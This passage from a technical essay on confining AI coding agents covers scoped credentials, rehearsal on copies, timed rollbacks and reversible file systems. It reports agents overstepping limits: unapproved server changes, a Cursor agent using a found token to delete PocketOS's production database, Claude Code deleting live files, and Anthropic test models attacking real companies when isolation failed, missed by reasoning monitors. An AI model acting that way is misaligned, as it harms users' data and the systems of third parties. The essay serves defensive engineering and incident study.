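- An account that can start any Docker container can usually gain control of the whole server, because it can give a container access to the server's entire disk.
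- If the agent can edit a script that `sudo` lets it run as root, it can put any command in that script.

Granting read access separately from permission to make changes helps when a job begins with an investigation. In the server audit that Phil Rentier Digital describes, the agent needed only read access until the developer had approved two fixes. If the developer had waited until then to grant permission to make changes, and limited it to those two fixes, the agent could not have made its seven unapproved changes.

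Even reading a server's settings sometimes requires root. On a standard Ubuntu server, an ordinary account can't run `ufw status`, so the administrator would have to allow that exact command through `sudo`, along with `sshd -T`, which prints the SSH settings, including the port. An agent allowed to run both could discover the conflict over port 2222 without having permission to enable the firewall. But a person who ran the agent's proposed commands without reading those outputs would cause the same lockout.

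When the agent has to change the firewall, the administrator can let it use a small script instead of `ufw` itself. Root owns the script, and the agent can run it but not edit it. The script looks up the port SSH is using, opens that port, turns on the firewall and refuses any request to close the port. As long as the agent has no other root access, it can change the firewall only through the script, so this protection, unlike a hook, doesn't depend on recognizing risky commands. However, somebody must write a script for each kind of change and foresee what the agent will need.

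### One credential for everything: PocketOS

Least privilege also applies to credentials, which give an agent rights on systems other than the machine it runs on. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, lost its production database through one such credential. The deletion happened on April 24, 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*.

Crane, the founder of PocketOS, gives the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. According to Crane, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor was working in staging, a separate environment for testing changes, when it found that some credentials didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. To do so, it searched for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to its task.

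PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token could also delete storage. The agent sent one request, and within nine seconds Railway had deleted the volume that held the production database, along with its backups. The next morning, rental customers arrived to collect cars, and the businesses had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails.

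Crane blames Cursor for advertising guardrails against destructive actions that failed to stop this one. The agent had also been given written rules against guessing and destructive commands, but the rule it later quoted about destructive commands was about `git`, the program that manages versions of code, and didn't mention storage volumes. Vaughan (2026), in *The Nine-Second Database Deletion*, adds that Cursor ran the agent with no operating-system sandbox and that nobody had to approve the command.

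The founder's case against Railway is stronger because it concerns what the company's systems allowed. They accepted the deletion without confirmation, kept the backups in the volume they were meant to protect, and let a token meant for domains delete data. Crane says that Railway had nevertheless promoted a connection for AI agents the day before the deletion, and that 30 hours afterward the company still couldn't say whether recovery was possible.

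Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, replied at first that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible." The company's longer reply, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, concedes much of the criticism. Users could restore a volume within 48 hours of deleting it through Railway's website, but a deletion requested directly by a program took effect at once. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both. It also recovered the database, as the backups had only appeared to be lost. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that the founder confirmed the recovery.

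Crane says that every Railway token was effectively root. Abdelwahab replies that tokens could be limited to a workspace, a project or even one environment, but admits that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. A token limited to staging would have prevented the loss, but PocketOS needed its token to manage domains, presumably for its live service. The limits Abdelwahab lists restrict where a token works, not which operations it allows, so a token limited to production might still have been able to delete the database.

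PocketOS also left the token where the agent could read it. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* criticizes the company for this, and the founder says PocketOS would never have stored the token if it had known what the token could do. That is only a partial defense, because even a token limited to domains could take a customer's website offline.

A sandbox that limits only where the agent can write would not have hidden the token. Blocking the network would have stopped the request, but an agent that manages hosted services needs to connect to the hosting company, so its credential has to limit what the agent can do there.

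Railway now promotes a connection for agents that uses short-lived tokens, keeps none on disk, and lets the user choose which projects the agent can reach. Abdelwahab goes too far in concluding that, because the connection offers only a fixed set of tools, "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue." A fixed set of tools can include harmful ones, and an agent can do damage before a short-lived token expires, since the damage at PocketOS took only nine seconds.

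Credentials that expire quickly mainly protect against forgotten ones, because an agent that finds an expired token in an old file can't use it. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the scope and lifetime of the tokens Codex uses during a task after researchers found a way to steal them.

SSH can similarly limit an agent's access. An administrator can issue a certificate that allows logins for 30 minutes, or tie a key to a single command, so that the server runs that command whatever the agent requests. But the server checks a certificate's expiry only at login, so a session can outlast it. A time limit also doesn't restrict what the agent does while logged in, and the agent in the firewall example could still have locked out its user in the first minute.

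### Rehearsal on a copy

In a rehearsal, the agent makes the change on a copy of the server before anybody makes it on the original. The agent can have full administrator rights on the copy, so confining it there doesn't prevent it from doing the job. A virtual machine made from a recent image of the server works well because it includes the server's actual SSH settings and firewall rules.

In the firewall example, the agent would run `ufw --force enable` on the copy, and a new login to port 2222 would fail. The agent could then correct its commands, run them on a fresh copy and confirm that the login works. The person or agent changing the live server would use the corrected commands.

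A generic test machine would be worse than no rehearsal, because the faulty commands would succeed there with SSH on the usual port 22, and the user would then apply them to the live server with more confidence. Even a good copy usually has a different network address, so a firewall rule that names the live server's address may behave differently on the copy. The hosting company's own firewall may also treat the two machines differently.

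The copy must not be able to change the original. 24tv.ua's *Claude Code удалил 48 000 файлов пользователя без его согласия* retells a developer's September 2026 Reddit report that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 live files. The developer had told the agent to work on copies and leave the live files alone. The last of 11 tasks was to rebuild a test directory called the mirror, which contained 614 Windows junctions. Junctions look like ordinary folders but are links, and these led to the live files.

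When the agent cleared the mirror, it followed the links and deleted everything it found. It deleted 55,550 files, of which only about 7,300 should have been deleted. The deletion took 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, which notes that the developer later removed the post. The figures come from one person's account, though the mechanism is plausible.

The agent may have treated its deletions as allowed under the instruction, because every path it deleted began inside the mirror. An account with permission to change only the copied files would have blocked the deletions outside the mirror, since Windows checks permissions on the file a link leads to. Similarly, PocketOS's agent was working in staging but could access a credential for production. Anyone giving an agent a copy of a server should first remove the copy's passwords and tokens for live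 systems and block its network access to them.

### Which limits would have kept the connection

The table applies these measures to the firewall example.

| Measure | Would it have prevented the lockout? | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox with its own network | Yes | The agent can't change the server's firewall |
| Account that can restart only the web server | Yes | The agent can't change the server's firewall |
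| Account that can only read | Yes, while only the agent acts | A person may run the same faulty commands |
| Short-lived credential for this server | No | The agent can do the damage before it expires |
| Rehearsal on a copy | Yes, if the copy uses port 2222 and somebody tests a new login | The copy may differ from the live server |
| Root-owned script that always opens the SSH port | Yes | Somebody has to write and test the script |

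Only the rehearsal and the script let the agent help tighten the firewall while still protecting the connection. Both require someone to check which port SSH actually uses, either in the test login or in the script. An owner making this change once would probably choose the rehearsal, while a company making it on 200 servers has good reason to write the script.

### Isolation in the prompt and isolation in the network

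People can be wrong about whether an environment is isolated. In the cybersecurity tests mentioned earlier, Anthropic gave its models a fictional scenario and asked them to retrieve a secret piece of text from a target machine. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in environments run by an outside partner gave them access. In four incidents, Claude models broke into real organizations' systems.

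Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents on July 30, 2026, after searching about 141,000 test transcripts. That search missed some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident, from January. At least one environment was therefore open to the internet about half a year before Anthropic found the problem. A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

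The models responded to the false statement in different ways. Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation despite clear evidence that it wasn't. In modified replays of the session, it stopped only after researchers gave it unambiguous evidence. An internal research model checked whether the internet was real and concluded that it was on a replica of the entire internet. It later recognized its error and stopped, but in most replays it carried on.

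Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company. It assumed the company was part of the exercise because the model could reach the company from the exercise network and the fictional target had the same name. None of the prompts specified which systems the model was allowed to attack. When replays included clues that the attack was unauthorized, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often.

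Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but later found that recklessness and biased reasoning had also contributed. It still believes none of them would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. In simulated repeats of the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Better training reduced the harmful actions, but a closed network would have protected the real companies from all three models.

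The incidents show the difference between isolation stated in a prompt and isolation enforced by the network. If the statement "You do not have internet access" is false, it gives the model no reason to hold back and can even make real systems look simulated. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead. This instruction still applies when the network is open by mistake, though the model may disobey it. A network block works regardless of what the model believes or decides, unless the model finds a flaw in the barrier.

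A model's mistaken belief can also mislead a second model monitoring it. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated. A network block avoids this failure because it doesn't depend on the model's reasoning.

Anthropic says it had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the environment, and has since added others. High-risk internal tests now run in stronger sandboxes, and an automated monitor blocks attempts to escape and ends the test. The company's computing clusters also block outbound traffic by default.

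Its guidance for partners calls for testing environments whose only outside connection is to the model itself. Partners should verify this isolation before every evaluation and have the model try to escape under close supervision. They should also confirm that the task can be solved, because agents facing an impossible task often look for a way around it.

An administrator rehearsing a task on a copy of a system may tell the agent "this is only a staging server." That claim may be false, and the agent may take greater risks because of it. Before the agent starts, the administrator should use the agent's account to try to reach the live server and an outside address from the copy. Both attempts should fail, and the only outside connection that works should be the one the agent needs to reach its model. The administrator should repeat this test if the network changes. According to OpenAI, Codex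 can also log every network request that its proxy allows or denies, so the administrator can check afterward whether anything got out.

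## Changes that undo themselves, and other ways back in

Network engineers configure distant routers remotely, so a bad command can mean a long drive to fix one. For at least twenty years they have had tools for recovering from bad commands. The main one is timed rollback, which reverses a change automatically unless someone confirms it within a set time. If the change cuts the connection, nobody can confirm it, so the router returns to its old settings. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of language models in network operations, lists monitoring after a change, with rollback if necessary, as the last of five usual stages of network work.

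### How a timed rollback works

1. Save the working state, such as the current firewall rules.
2. Start a timer that will restore this state.
3. Apply the change.
4. Test from outside whether the machine still accepts logins.
5. If it does, cancel the timer. If it doesn't, wait for the timer to run out.

The timer has to start before the change, because the change may cut the connection before another command can arrive. It also has to run on the machine being changed, because a timer on the user's laptop could only send the repair over SSH, which the change has broken. The timer should run outside the SSH session, since a program started inside a session may stop when the session ends.

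If no confirmation arrives, the old settings come back, whatever the reason. An agent on the server may have lost its link to the model, for example, or its harness may be stuck waiting for output.

### Four tools and their default times

NETCONF is a standard protocol for configuring network devices. *NETCONF Protocol* (Enns, 2011) defines a "confirmed commit", in which the device activates a new configuration but must reverse it unless a second commit arrives within a time limit. The default limit is 600 seconds, and one example in the standard sets it to 120. The client can also cancel the commit to reverse a mistake sooner.

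Junos, the operating system on Juniper's routers, can undo a change automatically with the `commit confirmed` command. According to Juniper's *Commit the Configuration*, the router checks the syntax, activates the new configuration and returns to the previous one after ten minutes unless the user enters `commit` or `commit check`. The router also keeps up to 49 earlier configurations, so an administrator can go back further by hand. In a demonstration by Rayka, the user deletes the router's SSH service with the timer set to one minute and loses the connection. The router restores the service a minute later.

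Linux has narrower tools. Netplan manages network settings on Ubuntu, and its command `netplan try` waits 120 seconds for confirmation. The request to add it, Launchpad's *'netplan try' feature in netplan 0.35*, explains that the network needs this time to settle. Martin Krafft first wrote `iptables-apply`, a tool for firewall rules, in 2006. Its default wait is ten seconds, according to the current manual.

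| Tool | Default time | What it restores | How to confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| NETCONF confirmed commit | 600 seconds | Device configuration | Send a second commit |
| Junos `commit confirmed` | 10 minutes | Device configuration | Enter `commit` or `commit check` |
| `netplan try` | 120 seconds | Network settings | Answer the prompt or send a signal |
| `iptables-apply` | 10 seconds | Firewall rules | Type "y" |

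Ten seconds is very short for an agent, whose model may need most of that time to write its next command. Some networks also take over a minute to settle, according to Netplan, so a short timer can reverse a good change. With a long timer, a user who is locked out has to wait longer for the change to be reversed.

### The firewall example with a two-minute timer

In the earlier firewall example, SSH uses port 2222, the firewall is off, and the agent on the user's laptop has opened only port 22. `ufw` has no timer of its own, but systemd can supply one. Before the agent turns on the firewall, the harness sends this command to the server:

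`sudo systemd-run --unit=undo-ufw --on-active=2min --timer-property=AccuracySec=1s /usr/sbin/ufw disable`

It tells systemd to turn the firewall off again in two minutes. Without the accuracy setting, systemd could act up to a minute late.

| Time | What happens | New logins |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | The harness starts the timer on the server | Work |
| 0:05 | The agent runs `ufw --force enable` | Fail |
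| 0:10 | The harness tries to cancel the timer through a new login and can't get in | Fail |
| 2:00 | systemd runs `ufw disable` | Work |
| 2:05 | The harness logs in again and reports the failed change to the agent | Work |

The lockout lasts just under two minutes. The agent can then look up the SSH port, run `ufw allow 2222/tcp` and try again with a fresh timer. On the second attempt the new login succeeds, and the harness cancels the timer.

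Turning the firewall off is the right way to undo the change here only because the firewall was off to begin with. The agent's rule for port 22 stays in the configuration but has no effect. On a server that already had a working firewall, `ufw disable` would remove its protection, so the timer would have to restore the saved rules instead.

### Confirming through a new login

An agent that cancels the timer through an already open session can turn a two-minute fault into a lasting lockout. *iptables-apply* (Krafft and GW, 2010) therefore prompts the user with "Can you establish NEW connections to the machine?" (capitals in the original).

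The harness can combine the test and the confirmation by sending the cancellation over a fresh connection:

`ssh -o ControlPath=none -o BatchMode=yes -o ConnectTimeout=5 server sudo systemctl stop undo-ufw.timer`

If the login fails, the cancellation never reaches the server. The command also has to reach the server through the address the user normally connects to. The hosting company Ahosting points out that IPv4 and IPv6, the two kinds of internet address, have separate firewall rules. A test over IPv6 could succeed while the firewall blocks the user's normal IPv4 connection.

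NETCONF's default protects against a dropped session but doesn't test whether anybody could open a new one. The confirming commit must come from the session that made the change, and the device reverts the change if that session ends. The standard also lets the client attach a token to the change, so that any session presenting the token can confirm it. The client can then log in again and confirm from the new session.

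Software can also confirm a change. Juniper describes a management platform, Junos Space, that sends a confirmed commit and then checks the change on the device. It confirms the commit only if the check succeeds. If the check fails or returns no result in time, the device goes back to its previous configuration. A harness that tests the login works the same way and doesn't depend on the agent's judgment of the result.

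Research on network agents has also moved toward testing behavior. *NetConfArena* (2026) gives agents 480 configuration tasks in which they can observe the network, make changes and correct mistakes. It checks how the network behaves instead of comparing the result with a single reference answer. The faulty rules in the firewall example would match a textbook answer but fail this kind of test.

### Two minutes or two hours

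The lockout after the server audit lasted two hours, about 60 times as long as the one in the example. The average cost of a change depends on how often changes go wrong and how often the rollback works:

D = p(T + qR)

D is the expected time locked out per change, p is the chance that a change causes a lockout, T is the length of the timer, q is the chance that the rollback fails, and R is the time it takes to get back in by hand. Without a timer, D is pR.

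Nobody has measured p for AI agents, so suppose that one change in 100 causes a lockout and that R is two hours. A company that makes 1,000 changes a year can then expect ten lockouts.

| Arrangement | Expected time locked out per year |
|---|---|
| No timer | 20 hours |
| Two-minute timer that always works | 20 minutes |
| Two-minute timer that fails one time in 20 | 80 minutes |
| One-minute timer that fails one time in 20 | 70 minutes |
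| Two-minute timer that fails one time in 40 | 50 minutes |

In the third row, failed rollbacks cause 60 of the 80 minutes. Making the rollback more reliable therefore saves more time than shortening the timer, and a shorter timer also risks undoing good changes.

Faster manual repair would also help. Phil Rentier Digital blames an hour of the two-hour lockout on never having tested the provider's console. If testing the console cut the manual repair time R to one hour, the 80 minutes would fall to 50.

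The gap is wider when a company makes the same faulty change on 200 servers. Repairing them one after another at two hours each would take 400 hours, although the later repairs would go faster once somebody knew the cause. With a timer on each server, all 200 would accept logins again after two minutes.

### When the rollback doesn't work

An agent can confirm a change it hasn't tested. Piping in the answer, as in `echo y | iptables-apply`, confirms the new rules immediately, much as `--force` skips the warning from `ufw`. An agent with administrator access can also stop the rollback timer. Teldat's *Check Commit Confirmation* describes a router setting that requires confirmation after a commit. In its example, a user deletes the SSH service by mistake and the router restores it after ten seconds. The setting keeps a user from forgetting to start the timer, but a careless agent could still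 confirm without checking.

People more often forget to confirm at all. On the mailing list of NANOG, a group of North American network operators, an engineer describes always using `commit confirmed 5` and turning over an egg timer that beeps after three minutes. Without the timer, the engineer forgets and the router reverts a good change. An agent that forgets may tell the user that the firewall is on, only for the rollback to turn it off two minutes later and expose the server. The harness should check the firewall again after the deadline, before the agent reports success.

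A reboot can also cancel the timer. systemd keeps the timer from the firewall example in memory, whereas `ufw enable` saves its setting to disk. If the server restarts within the two minutes, the firewall comes back on without the timer. It is safer to change only the rules in memory, test them, and save them to disk after confirmation, so that a restart before then brings back the old rules. Enns requires a NETCONF device that reboots during the waiting period to restore its earlier configuration. The RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* later amended the wording of that requirement, so a particular device's behavior is worth testing.

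Sometimes the rollback has a bug. A user removed one of a server's addresses, ran `netplan try` and lost SSH, and the connection didn't return after two minutes. Hershberger (2025), in *Try does not recover network*, traced the fault to the way Netplan restored the old files. The service that manages the network didn't pick them up because systemd had to reload its own configuration first. A later Launchpad entry records a fix for the newest version but still lists several older Ubuntu releases as affected. According to Netplan's manual, users should verify that a rollback has happened, but that is hard for someone who can't log in. If 200 servers ran the same version, such a bug would make the timed rollback fail on all of them.

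A rollback restores only what somebody saved. In the server audit, the agent broke the SSH configuration and emptied the file that lists root's accepted keys. Neither `netplan try` nor `iptables-apply` saves those files, so neither would have helped. A timed rollback would have to restore both files from saved copies, with their original permissions, and then restart SSH.

The source code of `iptables-apply` contains two more gaps:

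- The script deletes its copy of the old rules if it receives a hang-up signal, which Linux sends when a terminal session closes. If the session closes during the ten seconds, the script may have nothing left to restore.
- On some servers it first stops fail2ban, a program that blocks addresses after repeated failed logins, and it restarts fail2ban only if the user confirms the new rules. After a rollback, the old firewall is back but fail2ban stays off.

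Agents that share a machine can undo each other's work. Enns warns that reversing a shared configuration may also remove changes from other sessions, and strongly suggests locking the configuration first. Suppose one agent starts a two-minute timer that will restore a saved set of firewall rules, and a minute later a second agent opens a port for a new service. If the first agent's change fails, the rollback also closes the port the second agent opened.

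### Out-of-band access

When the timer fails, the user needs out-of-band access, a way into the machine that doesn't use its ordinary network connection. On a rented server this is usually the hosting provider's console, a web page that shows the machine's screen and passes on keystrokes. Some providers also have a rescue system, a small separate operating system that the machine can start from so that the administrator can edit the files on its disk. Borecraft's guide to securing servers names both routes at the hosting company Hetzner and tells readers to verify them before they need them. The rescue system works even if the server's passwords are lost, but the server's websites are offline while it runs.

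The console works even when the firewall, the routes or the SSH service is broken. It still asks for a password, and many administrators who log in only with keys have never set one or don't remember it. Ahosting recommends finding the console and logging in "on an ordinary afternoon." To keep the console usable if SSH fails, an agent should not change the root password or disable console logins in the same job as a change to SSH.

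Second Brain Chronicles' *Deploy Succeeded. Locked Out Ten Minutes Later* describes a February 2026 evening when several of these routes failed in turn. The blogger had copied 616 files to a server and then tried to log in to set up its web server, but the server rejected the key. The correct key was in a password manager, under the name of a company that had stopped hosting the server months before. Repeated attempts led fail2ban to block the blogger's address. The provider's console still worked, but the blogger didn't know the root password and had to reset it through the provider's control panel. The blogger then wrote a web server configuration from memory, but it referred to files that didn't exist, and the blogger gave up for the evening.

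The blogger came back at 11:16 p.m. and finished in about four minutes. A VPN connection got around the block because fail2ban was monitoring only the server's public address. About six hours had passed, but most of that was a deliberate break, so the case is better evidence of how recoveries go wrong than of how long they must take. The blogger doesn't blame an AI agent for any of it.

A timed rollback would not have helped that evening, because no change to the server had caused the lockout. The VPN solved the problem this time, but it had been useless after the server audit, when the SSH service itself was down. Two ways in are therefore much more useful if they don't rely on the same part of the server. The blogger also added a rule to a file of standing instructions to test an SSH login before any work on the server and stop if it fails. An agent that followed the rule would not have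 made the repeated attempts that led to the block.

It is harder to decide whether the agent should have the console too. The agent in the server audit used the console to make the final repair. But a provider's control panel can often be used to delete the whole server, and PocketOS lost its database through a credential for its hosting company. A person can keep the control panel login and use it only when the timer has failed.

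### Snapshots and reversible file systems

A snapshot saves the state of files at one moment so that somebody can restore them later, much like the first step of a timed rollback. An administrator can take one before an agent starts work, and file systems such as ZFS and Btrfs can do this almost instantly. But restoring a snapshot of the whole disk also discards any changes other people have made since. Git can reverse changes more selectively, but it covers only the files that somebody has added to it, and it keeps their history in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete.

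*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that such copies are often missing when people need them. Among the reports of damage that mentioned whether recovery was possible, 40 percent described a permanent loss, 29 percent a recovery that took substantial work, and only 31 percent an easy repair. In 68 percent of the reports that described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened.

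YoloFS, a file system built by researchers, records an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. The agent sees the disk as if its edits and deletions had happened, but the original files stay as they were. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent a list of every file the command created, changed or deleted. The agent can return to any earlier snapshot, and can also undo that return. At the end, the user reviews the combined changes and accepts or discards them. The agent can't accept its own changes, so it can't confirm them blindly.

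To test YoloFS, the researchers wrote 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. In some tasks the agent could have read the script beforehand, while in others the harmful code was inside a compiled program. Without YoloFS, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 let the damage happen in ten of the 11 tasks. In the remaining task, it inspected the program and asked the user first. With YoloFS, the same agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks, although nobody had told it to look for any.

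In the remaining three tasks, the agent saw the changes and considered them normal. One script copied a project's source code to a new place and then deleted the original, which the agent thought was an ordinary part of deployment. The real files were still intact because nobody had accepted the changes. But no users took part in the experiment, so it doesn't show how many would have caught what the agent missed. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, and a deleted folder would be much easier to overlook in a list of several thousand changed files.

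A second experiment measured whether this protection gets in the way, using 112 simple file tasks.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Requests to the user per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS more than halved Claude Code's permission requests, because the agent could work inside the project folder without asking. The count covers only requests that held up the agent, so it leaves out the final review, which may be the longest part of the user's work. In a test that repeatedly built the Linux kernel, YoloFS ran about as fast as an ordinary file system and took an extra 3.5 seconds to apply more than 100,000 files at the end.

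None of this would have kept the connection open in the firewall example. `ufw enable` writes a setting to a file, which YoloFS could hold back, but it also immediately changes the rules in the running kernel. If the user then discarded the agent's changes, the file would show the firewall as off while the kernel kept blocking port 2222. A faulty SSH configuration causes a lockout later. While YoloFS holds the file back, the real SSH service keeps using the old one, so a login test succeeds. The user is locked out after accepting the change, when SSH restarts. That restart therefore needs its own timer to undo the change and a new login to test it.

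Some actions can't be reversed. YoloFS asks the user before an agent reads files in sensitive places, because an agent that has read a password can't unread it. A rollback also can't unsend an email or a request telling another company's system to delete something. Databases are only partly recoverable. If a car rental business restores last night's snapshot at noon, it gets back the bookings an agent deleted but loses every booking customers made that morning. The snapshot also has to be stored where the agent can't delete it, unlike the backups at PocketOS.
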